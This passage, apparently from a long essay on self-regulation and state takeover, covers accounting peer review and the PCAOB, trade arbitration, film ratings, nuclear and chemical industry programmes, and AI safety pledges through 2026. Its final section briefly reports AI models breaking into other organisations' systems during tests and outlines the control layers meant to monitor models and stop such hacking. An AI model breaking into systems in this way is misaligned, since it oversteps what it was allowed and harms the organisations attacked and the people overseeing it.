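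Andersen did then suffer for its damaged reputation. Clients began leaving within weeks, a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it collapsed. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, when almost nothing was left of the firm. Its collapse was as large a penalty as private enforcement could impose, but it came after Enron's shareholders had lost their money.

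The Public Oversight Board voted in January 2002 to dissolve itself, after the SEC's chair announced a plan to replace it. In a final statement quoted by Hilary and Lennox, the board complained that the profession had resisted or rejected further reform, and that some people saw the board as a "shield" for accountants. It added that peer review had lost credibility because people thought it "clubby" and not rigorous enough.

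The SEC published its plan in June 2002. According to Williams, the SEC found several faults in self-regulation, including unreliable funding, inconsistent reviews, voluntary membership, ineffective sanctions and secret proceedings. The SEC proposed new private boards, independent of the profession, to oversee auditors. In the same week WorldCom, a telephone company, admitted that it had recorded about $3.8 billion of ordinary expenses as assets. Congress then wrote much of the SEC's plan into the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which only three members voted against. The president signed it five weeks after WorldCom's announcement.

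The SEC Historical Society's online history, *Auditing the Auditors*, describes independent oversight as more than thirty years in the making, starting with the collapse of Westec, an oil and mining company, in 1965. In the 1980s, Congress held hearings on companies that changed auditors to get a more favorable opinion. The AICPA and the SEC tightened some rules, and in 1986 the Public Oversight Board urged Congress not to legislate until it was clear how well the profession had responded. As late as May 2002, the GAO, Congress's audit agency, was still reporting on recommendations to improve self-regulation (*The Accounting Profession*, 2002).

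Scandal clearly mattered in 2002, but earlier scandals had not produced a public regulator. This time the losses were larger, and two enormous frauds came to light within months of each other. American stocks lost about half their value, nearly $8.5 trillion, between March 2000 and September 2002, though mostly for reasons other than fraud. Legislators in 1977 could also reasonably let the profession try peer review first, but by 2002 the profession had tried it for 25 years and its overseer had given up on peer review.

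### The powers of the new board

The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers firms that audit listed companies, writes auditing standards, inspects audits and punishes violations. The board is legally a private nonprofit corporation, but the SEC appoints its members and must approve its budget and rules.

| | Peer review | PCAOB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who inspects | Other accountants, usually a firm that the reviewed firm chose | The board's own staff |
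| How often | Every three years | Every year for firms with more than 100 listed clients, and every three years for most others |
| Who funds the overseer | Accounting firms, through dues | Listed companies and, since 2010, brokers, through a compulsory fee |
| Who writes the standards | The AICPA | The board, with the SEC's approval |
| What the public sees | An overall opinion on the firm | Faults in particular audits; criticisms of quality control stay secret if the firm fixes them within a year |
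| Penalties | Mostly corrective steps | Fines, and bans on auditing listed companies |

Congress put private auditors under public oversight, and the fee ended the overseer's dependence on the profession. But companies still hired and paid their own auditors, as they had before.

The Act allowed the board to delegate standard-setting to a professional group. According to the SEC Historical Society's *From the Ground Up*, the board decided almost at once to write the standards itself, because it did not want to seem to cede authority to the profession it regulated. The AICPA was reluctant to give up the work. In March 2003 it published its own draft standard, and the SEC replied that all standards now had to go through the board and the commission.

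A month later the board adopted all of the AICPA's auditing standards on an interim basis, since it had no others. The AICPA owned the copyright, so the board needed a contract to use the text, and each standard had to carry the AICPA's copyright notice until the board amended it. The state's new regulator thus absorbed the AICPA's rules word for word and replaced them only gradually.

The board lost some of its political support over Auditing Standard No. 2, which set rules for how auditors examine a company's internal controls. These are procedures for preventing errors and fraud, such as requiring two people to approve a payment. Companies complained that the work cost more than it was worth, and the board replaced the standard with a simpler one after three years. Bill Gradison, a founding member, recalled that circumstances had favored the board until this dispute.

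The AICPA kept peer review for firms with only private clients. Lennox and Pittman (2010) found that the PCAOB used peer review reports to decide which weaker firms to inspect in its first round. After the board began its work, however, many firms left the peer review programme, which shrank the private record the board had drawn on.

### Whether public inspection did better

When a regulator finds more faults, it may have become stricter, or audits may have become worse. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett avoided this ambiguity in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020) by studying investors instead of inspection reports. The study had circulated since 2015 as *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*.

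Their idea was that a share price should move more on a piece of earnings news if investors believe the figures. Suppose that analysts expect a company to earn $1.00 a share and it reports $1.10. Investors who trust the accounts will bid the price up. If they suspect that managers invented the extra ten cents, they will react less. The relationship is roughly:

unusual change in share price = constant + *b* × earnings surprise

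The change in price covers the three days around the announcement, adjusted for market movements. The surprise is actual earnings minus the analysts' median forecast. The number *b*, which accountants call the earnings response coefficient, measures how strongly investors respond to the surprise.

The researchers compared *b* before and after public inspections began. Inspectors reached auditors at different times. They made limited inspections of the four largest American audit firms in 2003 and began full inspections of large firms in 2004. The control group was foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors were not in the first inspections. For example, if *b* rose from 1.00 to 1.25 for American companies and from 1.00 to 1.05 for foreign ones, the researchers would attribute only the additional 0.20 to the new system.

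The actual increase was almost 20%. It became statistically significant after the board published the results of its 2003 inspections, and grew after the full inspections. As the researchers had expected, the effect was concentrated in profitable companies, because investors respond little to losses, which tend to be temporary.

The main difficulty is that the 2002 Act changed many things at once, including the rules on internal controls. The increase was even stronger among companies exempt from the requirement for an auditor to assess those controls, so that rule probably doesn't explain it. It also wasn't concentrated among Andersen's former clients, which would have had the greatest need to show that their accounts were reliable after Enron. The board inspected small auditors over a three-year rollout that had little overlap with the Act's other rules, and a comparison of those inspected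 early with those inspected later again showed an increase.

This is fairly strong evidence that the new system made investors trust accounts more, but weaker evidence that audits improved, since a public inspector could have reassured investors while achieving little. The study also can't separate the effect of inspections from that of new standards or penalties, and it does not weigh the benefits against the costs. Two of the three researchers had held advisory or research positions at the PCAOB, though the board did not fund the work.

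Gipper and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Krishnan, Krishnan and Song of the PCAOB's first inspections of foreign auditors. The study compared clients whose audits the inspectors had examined with other clients of the same auditor. After the inspections, share prices followed reported earnings and asset values more closely, but only for the companies whose own audits the board had inspected. This suggests that an inspection may improve the audits that inspectors examine without changing how the rest of the firm works.

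### A leak at KPMG and locked files in China

If firms improve mainly the audits that inspectors will see, they benefit from knowing which audits those are. Between 2015 and 2017, senior people at KPMG obtained confidential PCAOB lists of the firm's audits due for inspection. They got the information from a former board employee whom KPMG had hired and from others who still worked at the board or had recently left. KPMG staff then reviewed some of the files again before the inspectors arrived. The firm paid the SEC a $50 million penalty in 2019.

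Critics had said that firms could prepare for peer reviewers. Hilary and Lennox had pointed out in 2005 that PCAOB inspectors also relied on interviews and documents and gave firms advance notice. The KPMG affair confirmed that firms could prepare for public inspectors too. But a state could punish the people involved, whereas a peer review programme could have done little more than expel the firm.

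The board also needs foreign governments' cooperation to use its powers abroad. The SEC Historical Society's *The March Forward* records inspections in more than 50 other jurisdictions, many of which set up their own audit regulators. Chinese authorities refused access from 2007, arguing that audit files might contain state secrets. In the next few years, 159 Chinese companies reached American investors by merging with listed shell companies, a route that avoids the scrutiny of a normal share offering. Many later left American exchanges amid allegations of fraud or false accounts.

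China agreed to inspections in 2022, after Congress had threatened to bar companies with uninspected auditors from trading in the United States. Like the Champagne wardens' bans, the threat punished traders for their home authorities' refusal to cooperate. The threat may need to be repeated. In February 2026, the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, told senators that access to Chinese audits would be one of the board's main issues, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Chinese auditor oversight set for renewed scrutiny under Atkins*.

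### The case against the board, and the reply

A former board member of more than four years made the critics' case in a 2026 article for the Cato Institute. The board can charge its costs to more than 8,400 listed companies, so it lacks the discipline of having to ask Congress for money. Its budget rose by 40% in four years, and in 2025 it spent more than the federal regulator of the whole derivatives market. In 2024 it inspected 930 audits at 232 firms. It found more deficiencies while fewer companies had to correct their accounts, which the former member takes as a sign that inspectors measure paperwork rather than audit quality.

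The article also criticizes the board for devoting about 27% of its enforcement orders between January 2022 and March 2025 to minor matters such as late forms. Other critics think the board has been too weak. Williams quotes a commentator who saw no effect from the board in the financial crisis of 2007–8, when companies with clean audit opinions failed one after another.

Minor cases accounted for only 6% of the fines, so the board does seem to have saved its heavy penalties for serious violations. Falling corrections and rising deficiencies could mean that inspectors are fussing over documents, that inspections have made auditors more careful, or that companies and auditors are less willing to admit mistakes. The complaint about money was reasonable while the SEC kept approving larger budgets, but the SEC has since shown that it can cut them.

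Defenders can cite considerable research. *The March Forward* describes a 2014 Harvard Business School review of more than 120 papers, which concluded that markets had benefited from the 2002 Act. A 2017 study of 127 frauds found that auditors had reported serious weaknesses in the company's internal controls beforehand in 30% of cases. Most of this evidence concerns the Act as a whole or its rules on internal controls, so it is less informative about inspections than the work of Gipper and colleagues. In Public Accountant's *Lasting legacy*, James Doty, a former chair of the board, pointed to 128 completed enforcement proceedings and to better audits. The number of proceedings shows that the board was active, but not whether it was effective.

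Large audit firms also came to accept the board. James Turley, who ran Ernst & Young at the time, recalled that the first inspection reports were "pretty ugly" at all the firms, but partners eventually found the process helpful. A critic might see this as a sign that the firms had become comfortable with their regulator.

### Retreat without abolition

The first serious threat to the board came from the courts. Under the 2002 Act, the SEC could remove board members only for good cause, and the president was understood to be able to remove SEC commissioners only on the same ground. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court held that this double protection unconstitutionally limited the president's control over the board. It struck down the board members' protection but let the board continue.

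The board survived, but the SEC could now remove its leaders at will. It removed one chair in 2021, under a Democratic president. In July 2025, under a Republican president, it pushed out another, Erica Williams, according to *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift* (Ho, 2026).

In February 2020 the Trump administration proposed moving the board's work into the SEC to save money and avoid duplication. Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chair, replied that the commission already had too much to do and lacked the staff and expertise for the job. He supported the board even though he thought it should be more aggressive. Doty said that ending the board would signal that good audits were no longer a priority. Congress did not act on the proposal. In 2025 the House passed a similar measure in a large budget bill, but the Senate parliamentarian ruled that it did not belong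 there.

The SEC could still weaken the board without new legislation. Thomson Reuters' *SEC approves PCAOB's 2026 budget with major cuts to spending* (2026) reports a 9.4% budget cut, to $362.1 million, and pay cuts of 52% for the chair and 42% for the other members. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders’ Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025) had reported in December that the PCAOB's staff had also shrunk. Atkins nevertheless said the board's mission "remains crucial", according to CFO Dive (2026).

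The new chair is Demetrios Logothetis, a retired Ernst & Young partner. In August 2026 the board planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). In September it cut back a 2024 standard on firms' quality control that had not yet taken full effect. It dropped a requirement that the largest firms bring in an outsider to help assess their quality control, and another that every registered firm design a quality control system even if it did no audits under the board's rules (Ho, *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism*).

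The SEC approved these changes on 2 November 2026. Vien, in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*, calls the revised standard the foundation of Logothetis's plan for inspectors to spend less time on individual audit files and more on firms' quality control systems. The Cato article had recommended a similar shift. This approach would be more efficient if a sound quality control system reliably produces sound audits, because inspectors could then learn about thousands of audits by examining one set of procedures.

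But peer reviewers also concentrated on quality control systems, and Andersen passed Deloitte's review in 2001. Unlike Deloitte's reviewers, the inspectors under the new plan would still work for the board and have legal powers, but they would probably be less likely to notice when a firm with excellent procedures fails to follow them for an important client.

The board still enforces its rules. *The Future Of PCAOB Enforcement After Post-Jarkesy Win* (Plotnick, 2026) reports that on 30 September a federal court in Washington ruled in the board's favour in a case brought by two anonymous auditors facing disciplinary proceedings. The PCAOB's *All Oversight Updates* (2026) shows that in November the board warned 97 delinquent firms that they would lose their registration, and created five specialist enforcement units. By late 2026 the state still had the power it took over in 2002, but was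 using it with less money and lighter rules.

### Britain's unfinished reform

Britain has not got as far. Carillion, a construction and outsourcing company, collapsed in January 2018 after KPMG had given its accounts clean opinions. That December, in a government-commissioned review, John Kingman recommended replacing the audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, with a stronger body created by Parliament and funded by a compulsory levy. The council lacked some basic powers and relied partly on voluntary payments from companies.

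Ministers accepted the main recommendation, consulted on it, and published detailed plans in 2022, but did not pass a law. In July 2024, six and a half years after Carillion failed, a new government promised only a draft bill. Possible reasons for the delay include Brexit, the pandemic, frequent changes of government, and companies' objections to the cost of the wider reforms.

The American Act passed within eight months of Enron's bankruptcy, while share prices were still falling and a second scandal was in the news. British ministers chose to review and consult first. That should have produced a better law, but public anger had faded by the time they had a plan. The Financial Reporting Council, which Kingman had wanted to replace in 2018, was still the regulator in 2023, when it fined KPMG £21 million over its Carillion audits.

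## Private regimes that lasted or held off legislation

Merchants, credit bureaus and accountants are a biased sample. Scholars write about them partly because the state stepped in, so these histories can't show how often private regimes end that way. Suppose a hundred trades police themselves and legislatures eventually take over in twenty. Someone who studies only those twenty will conclude that the state always steps in.

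Nobody can calculate what proportion of private orders lasted or held off legislation, because no complete list of them exists. The known cases are also a biased sample, since orders that collapsed without a law to replace them left few records. Cause and effect are hard to separate too. In a chapter on trade associations' environmental codes, Nash observes that codes have emerged in industries that citizens and governments distrust or think unsafe. Legislators are likely to target the same industries, so when a law follows a code, public distrust may have caused both.

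Private regimes that lasted can suggest what those absorbed into state law lacked. American business credit reporting is one example, because Congress largely left it out of the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. Other examples come from traders, entertainment companies and nuclear operators.

### Diamond dealers and cotton traders

Diamond dealers in New York often sell one another valuable stones on credit. A seller could ask for a lien, a legal claim on the stones until the buyer pays, but dealers have consistently preferred their own system. That system became a standard modern example of private order after Bernstein's *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992).

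Members of New York's Diamond Dealers Club must bring disputes with one another to its arbitrators. If a dealer ignores an award, the club posts his name and exchanges in other countries pass on the news, which leaves him few places to sell. Many dealers also belong to the same close Jewish communities, so a cheat may lose his standing with neighbours and relatives as well as his trade. Courts would struggle to match this, because a dishonest dealer can carry a fortune in stones onto a plane before his creditor gets a judgment.

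The club penalises members who sue one another instead of using its arbitrators. In Masten and Prüfer's model, traders who can sue have less reason to shun a known cheat, so the penalty might help. The club still operates, but workers in India now cut most of the world's diamonds, and exclusion from a New York club probably matters less to dealers with no family or business ties there.

The American cotton trade has had a private legal system since the mid-1800s. In later work, Bernstein found that its arbitrators decided cases quickly and cheaply and wrote reasoned opinions, and that traders promptly obeyed their awards. Most disputes never reached arbitration, and mills that answered a 1997 survey said they used it only when they had tried to settle and failed. Some traders punished a breach by refusing to deal for a set period or spreading a little gossip, then resumed cooperating.

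Bernstein argues that such forgiveness is less risky in the private system than in the public one. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs most American sales of goods, a court may interpret a contract in light of how the parties have behaved. A mill that accepts three late deliveries without complaint might therefore weaken its claim to prompt delivery the fourth time. Mansfield attracted merchants by turning their habits into law, but the same approach in the Code gives traders a reason not to be flexible.

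Sudden price changes are the hardest test for cotton traders. A farmer who has promised cotton at 80 cents a pound can gain a great deal by breaking the contract if the price reaches $2. In early 2011 prices passed $2, then collapsed, and many buyers around the world refused cotton they had agreed to take. The International Cotton Association in Liverpool publishes a list of firms that have ignored its arbitrators' awards, and its members may not trade with them. After 2011 the list grew long, so the association could not make everyone pay, but the system survived.

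### Arbitration with courts behind it

Businesses in many other trades also agree to let private arbitrators settle their disputes. Foster's fairy tale ends with the medieval law merchant revived in modern arbitration, but the state helped that revival a good deal.

Until the 1920s, most American courts let a trader back out of an agreement to arbitrate before the arbitrators ruled. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 made these agreements binding in interstate and foreign commerce and let the winner turn an award into a court judgment. A judge can set an award aside for reasons such as corruption or bias, but generally not because the arbitrators misread the law.

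The New York Convention of 1958 did something similar across borders. Suppose arbitrators in Paris order a Brazilian buyer to pay a German manufacturer $1 million. Brazil has joined the convention, so its courts must enforce the award unless the buyer can prove one of a few defences, such as not being told about the hearing. More than 170 countries have joined.

This counts as absorption, because the state enforced private decisions. But the 1925 Act let private judges keep their work and made their decisions harder to ignore, whereas in England the common-law courts took business away from the fair and staple courts.

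In *One More Time With Feeling*, Leeson disputes the claim that private arbitration always takes place in the shadow of the state. He has a fair point about the past, since American cotton traders had a private system decades before the 1925 Act. Modern arbitration is harder to judge. A loser who pays without a lawsuit may be protecting his reputation, or he may know that a court would seize his assets if he refused, and the record of payment would not show which.

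### Film and video-game ratings

American film studios introduced age ratings in November 1968, a few months after the Supreme Court indicated that states could set stricter standards for what minors may see. Video-game publishers followed in 1994, after senators held hearings on violent games and introduced a bill to create a federal ratings commission. Both private systems are still in use.

The ratings depend mainly on companies that stand between the producer and the audience. Cinemas turn children away, console makers allow only rated games on their machines, and large shops refuse unrated games. In undercover tests by the FTC, the share of unaccompanied children who could buy a game rated for people aged 17 and over fell from 85% in 2000 to 13% in 2013. For tickets to R-rated films, the share fell from 46% to 24%.

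The industries had reason to fear legislation, but legislators could threaten laws that the courts would not uphold. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent games to minors because it violated free speech. Shops were still refusing to sell such games to children two years later, perhaps because parents, who pay for many of the games, wanted them to. Legislatures can regulate most products without violating free speech, so ratings are a poor guide to what happens when the state is free to take over.

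### Nuclear operators and their inspectors

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, American nuclear operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. Its teams, which include experienced staff from other operators, grade each plant. The detailed results stay private, but chief executives learn how their plants compare, and the operators' mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

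Operators have a strong reason to correct a careless colleague, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. INPO can also appeal to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that INPO had twice revealed its own assessment to the commission. The commission then carried out its own inspection, and in one case ordered a shutdown.

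Peer reviewers in accounting had no public inspector to call in when they found dreadful audits.

None of these regimes is wholly independent of the state, though they need it to very different degrees.

| Regime | What a rule-breaker can lose | What the state supplies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diamond dealers | Access to exchanges, and standing in the community | Courts that can enforce awards, though dealers seldom use them |
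| Cotton traders | Business with other traders | Much the same |
| Commercial arbitration | Future business, and assets that a court can seize | Compulsion, in most countries |
| Film and game ratings | Access to cinemas, consoles and large shops | A threat of law, limited by free speech, and undercover tests |
| Nuclear operators | Standing among other operators, and cheaper insurance | A regulator that can close the plant |

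Diamond and cotton traders come closest to enforcing their rules without the state, but even they need its tolerance. Competitors who agree to shun someone may be breaking antitrust law, which forbids certain agreements to restrict trade. A court that applied the law strictly could therefore forbid the boycotts that keep traders honest.

### How little self-regulation is enough

Companies that fear a law have an incentive to do just enough to stop people asking for it. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, built an economic model of this idea in which consumers can campaign for regulation, but organising a campaign takes money and effort. Companies in the model can deter the campaign by restraining themselves voluntarily.

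Suppose that a strict pollution law would be worth 100 to a factory's neighbours, and that campaigning for it would cost them 30. If the factory does nothing, they gain 70 by campaigning. But if it voluntarily cleans up enough to be worth 70 to them, the law would add only 30, which is what the campaign would cost, so they have no reason to campaign. The factory avoids the rest of the cleaning, and the neighbours end up with 70, the same as if they had campaigned and won.

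The neighbours get less if they are harder to organise. If a campaign would cost 60, the factory needs to offer only 40, and if it would cost more than 100, the factory doesn't need to offer anything. These numbers also assume that the factory keeps its promise. If the neighbours' leaders move away or the newspapers lose interest, a new campaign becomes more expensive, and the factory can quietly do less than it promised.

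Maxwell and his co-authors tested the theory on releases of toxic chemicals and used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. Companies reduced their releases when membership rose. This fits the theory, although people who join conservation groups may also put pressure on companies as customers, employees or neighbours.

Egorov and Harstad's *Private Politics and Public Regulation* models a contest in which a company regulates itself to head off a regulator, while activists boycott it to make public regulation more likely. If there is no regulator, the activists boycott to win self-regulation instead. When a regulator is willing to act, a modest concession may therefore not end a boycott, because the activists want a law.

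### Testing whether voluntary action reduces demand for law

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested whether private regulation reduces support for legislation among voters, environmental activists and government officials. (They use "preempt" to mean forestall, not in the legal sense of one law overriding another.) They asked people whether they supported a strict law, then described voluntary action by companies and asked again.

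One question was about a ban on plastic containers for packaged food and drink. In the scenarios, either all or half of the manufacturers agreed to use recycled plastic, and the recycled share was either 70% or 30%. Other questions covered bluefin tuna, fuel efficiency, genetically modified food, insecticides and wind turbines.

The supporting information describes the two activist samples. In late 2013, 2,374 people with links to the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, completed the survey in return for a $1 donation to the society. The researchers also emailed 10,710 people who had signed a climate petition, and 1,722 responded.

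Modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less likely to want the stricter law. The effect was strongest when every company took part. In an article for Stanford's business school, Malhotra (2019) reported simulations of how often supporters of regulation would prevail:

| Voluntary action | Cases in which supporters of regulation prevail |
| --- | --- |
| None | 68% |
| Every company makes a weak promise | 16% |
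| Every company makes a strong promise | 4% |

The weak promise therefore achieved about four fifths of the strong one's reduction. Malhotra concluded that industry-wide greenwashing may work.

Some of the weak promises were fairly substantial, however. The weak tuna pledge closed 20% of the fish's waters to fishing, when only 2–3% of the world's oceans had such protection. Others required much less of companies. The weak fuel pledge required every new car to do at least 40 miles per gallon, which the researchers chose because it was close to the existing standard, although that standard applied to an average across cars. The results suggest that limited promises can work, but this doesn't necessarily extend to empty ones.

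The scenarios also asked people to suppose that companies would take the steps. In reality, people have to decide whether to believe the promise, and a broken one might increase demand for a law. Malhotra suggested that it may become more important for outside bodies to audit companies and publish their findings. Such audits could either revive demand for a law by exposing broken promises or help companies avoid one by confirming that they are keeping weak promises.

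### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry made a broad promise of this kind in October 1989. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public that viewed the industry favourably fell from 30% to 14%. In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies, so one company's carelessness hurt even the careful ones.

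The industry's main trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt its ten principles and six codes, which together included more than 100 management practices. The association's members, about 180 in all, produced most of the industry's output.

The codes required companies to have certain procedures but didn't set how much they had to reduce pollution. A company that had to reduce waste could redesign a chemical process or, as King and Lenox point out, use less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, which no outsider had to check. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had threatened to remove members that persistently ignored the rules but had never done so.

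King and Lenox compared members of the programme with non-members to see whether shame, shared values and advice from other members could replace penalties. They concluded that self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions, because companies can join for the reputation and then do little. The programme might even hide the worst companies, since outsiders find it harder to compare how companies respond to public pressure when all of them have signed the same code.

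The association responded to the criticism by changing the programme. In 2002 the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* quoted an industry representative saying that a new management system had replaced the codes and that a compulsory security programme now included outside verification. In the same article, Lenox acknowledged that the whole industry had been getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production.

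Responsible Care may still have helped the industry politically. It was broad and fairly undemanding, the combination that worked well in Malhotra's simulations. Congress did not overhaul the 1976 law on toxic chemicals until 2016, but it had many other reasons for delay, and it tightened the rules on air pollution in 1990, a year after the programme began.

### Public opinion on AI self-regulation

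No one appears to have published an experiment like Malhotra's for AI. The closest is a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed respondents pairs of imaginary regulatory proposals and asked which they preferred. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology firms were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

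Respondents preferred safety to innovation by 12 percentage points, but preferred government control to company control by only about 3. Chinese, German, British and American respondents preferred government control, Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation, and Indians and South Africans showed no clear preference. In questions about AI at work, respondents across all seven countries showed no clear preference between government and company control.

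American polls that ask only about this choice find a much larger gap. In *The AI Safety Majority*, a report by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, voters preferred required reviews of AI to voluntary ones by 65% to 22%. Much of the difference is probably due to method, because Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents had to weigh who was in charge against two other features. Someone who cares most about safety might accept company control if it came with the safer proposal.

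Many Americans also doubt AI companies' motives. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a June poll of 1,690 adults, 43% thought AI companies propose rules mainly to benefit themselves, only 9% thought they do so mainly to protect the public, and a third were unsure.

These surveys don't show whether a voluntary programme would reduce demand for an AI law, because nobody described one to respondents and then measured the change. A programme could still reduce demand even if initial support for regulation is strong. In Malhotra's simulations, too, supporters of a law usually prevailed until the whole industry made a weak promise. Distrust might make the same offer less persuasive for AI, particularly if some developers refused to join.

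### Why some regimes last

There are too few cases to measure how much each possible condition matters, but who gets hurt seems to matter most, as the research on fines and pollution suggested. Diamond dealers can stop trading with a cheat, but shoppers and investors could not withdraw their business from a credit bureau or an auditor because they were not its customers. This difference probably helps explain why the state took over part of the work of credit bureaus and auditors but left the diamond dealers largely alone.

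Nuclear power is an important exception, since an accident endangers a plant's neighbours as well as other operators. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) lasted partly because operators would also suffer from one another's accidents. Chemical companies had some of the same interest in each other's safety, but their Responsible Care programme had no outside inspectors to tell careful members from careless ones.

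Small groups have an advantage because members can watch one another. The largest accounting firms were also a small group, but critics thought their reviews clubby. The firms also competed, so when Andersen collapsed the others picked up its clients. Most American electric companies in 1979 had local monopolies, so an operator could lose a lot and gain little from another's disaster.

A private body must also be able to exclude people from something valuable. A cotton trader can refuse to buy from a cheat, and a console maker can keep an unrated game off its machines. A company expelled from the chemical association would have lost some prestige but could have gone on selling chemicals.

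When the harm falls on outsiders, a credible threat of legislation can make up for some of these weaknesses. Such threats helped produce film and game ratings and peer review in accounting, but they are hard to sustain. After Representative Moss's bill failed in 1978, the accounting profession had little reason to make its reviews stricter.

A scandal can create a private regime or, if one already exists, end it. Three Mile Island and Bhopal led companies to regulate themselves, whereas Enron and WorldCom discredited a private system already in place. INPO faced a similar embarrassment in 2002, when workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's lid. INPO and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had both missed the problem, so Congress could not present public inspection as the obvious remedy.

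## AI safety pledges and the groups that track them, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight promises to the White House about their most powerful models. They said they would keep these promises until regulations on the same issues came into force, so they presented the pledge as a precursor to regulation. More pledges followed over the next three years, and small groups of researchers and campaigners began to record whether companies kept them.

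### Eight promises to the White House

The first signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised to:

- test their models for dangerous behaviour, with help from outsiders
- share information about risks with governments and one another
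- protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because a thief who copied them could run the model
- reward outsiders who reported flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
- report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do
- research risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy
- apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer

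The July text covered only models more powerful than any already on the market. A company whose models never surpassed its rivals' best could therefore sign without building a model that the pledge covered. The September text covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues pointed out that only the promise of public reporting committed companies to publish anything. The White House created no way to monitor the other commitments. Someone outside a company could read its report on a new model without being able to tell whether it was protecting the model's weights.

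### Seoul and the companies' own frameworks

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Mistral of France and Zhipu of China (now Z.ai), and others joined later. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, records three outcomes the companies were expected to achieve.

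Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the next major summit, in February 2025. In a safety framework, a developer says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. The signatories also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves.

Anthropic already had a framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it first published in September 2023. OpenAI and Google had similar documents. Such a framework might say that if a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer will add filters and tighten security before release. Anyone can check that the document exists, but to know whether the developer kept the promise, an outsider would also need to see the test results, agree on what counts as help and find out whether the filters work.

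Companies also change their frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the research group METR, found that companies typically say they will update their policies periodically. A company can therefore weaken a promise without technically breaking it.

The promise to publish a safety framework was the easiest to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve companies that had kept it and six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline.

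### Invited inspectors and the White House Accord

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let third-party evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. It should be easy to find out whether the evaluators have arrived, but the public will learn their findings only if the companies let them publish them.

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. The signing followed a series of incidents in which the companies' models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control that each company agreed to set up:

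1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, and stop it from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

If a company names its auditor and committee, an outsider can verify that it has appointed them. But the auditor's report goes to the board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish it. Kumari writes in *US AI accord* that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method. They will meet to write the standards themselves.

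Before 2002, American law similarly left auditing standards to accountants, but it required listed companies to have an audit. The Accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. According to its text, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), it may eventually make sense to write the steps into law.

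In *Schellman CEO*, a Fortune article, Desai (2026) asked who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells AI assessments and might gain from stricter rules on who may perform them. The question is still fair, because the accounting profession spent 25 years trying to answer it with peer review.

### How the trackers keep score

When the companies signed up in Seoul, few people were checking their safety frameworks closely. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a forum post at the time, complained that people noticed which companies had safety plans but paid almost no attention to what the plans said or whether the companies followed them. Several trackers now do this work, using different methods.

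| Tracker | What it scores | Latest edition | Some results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
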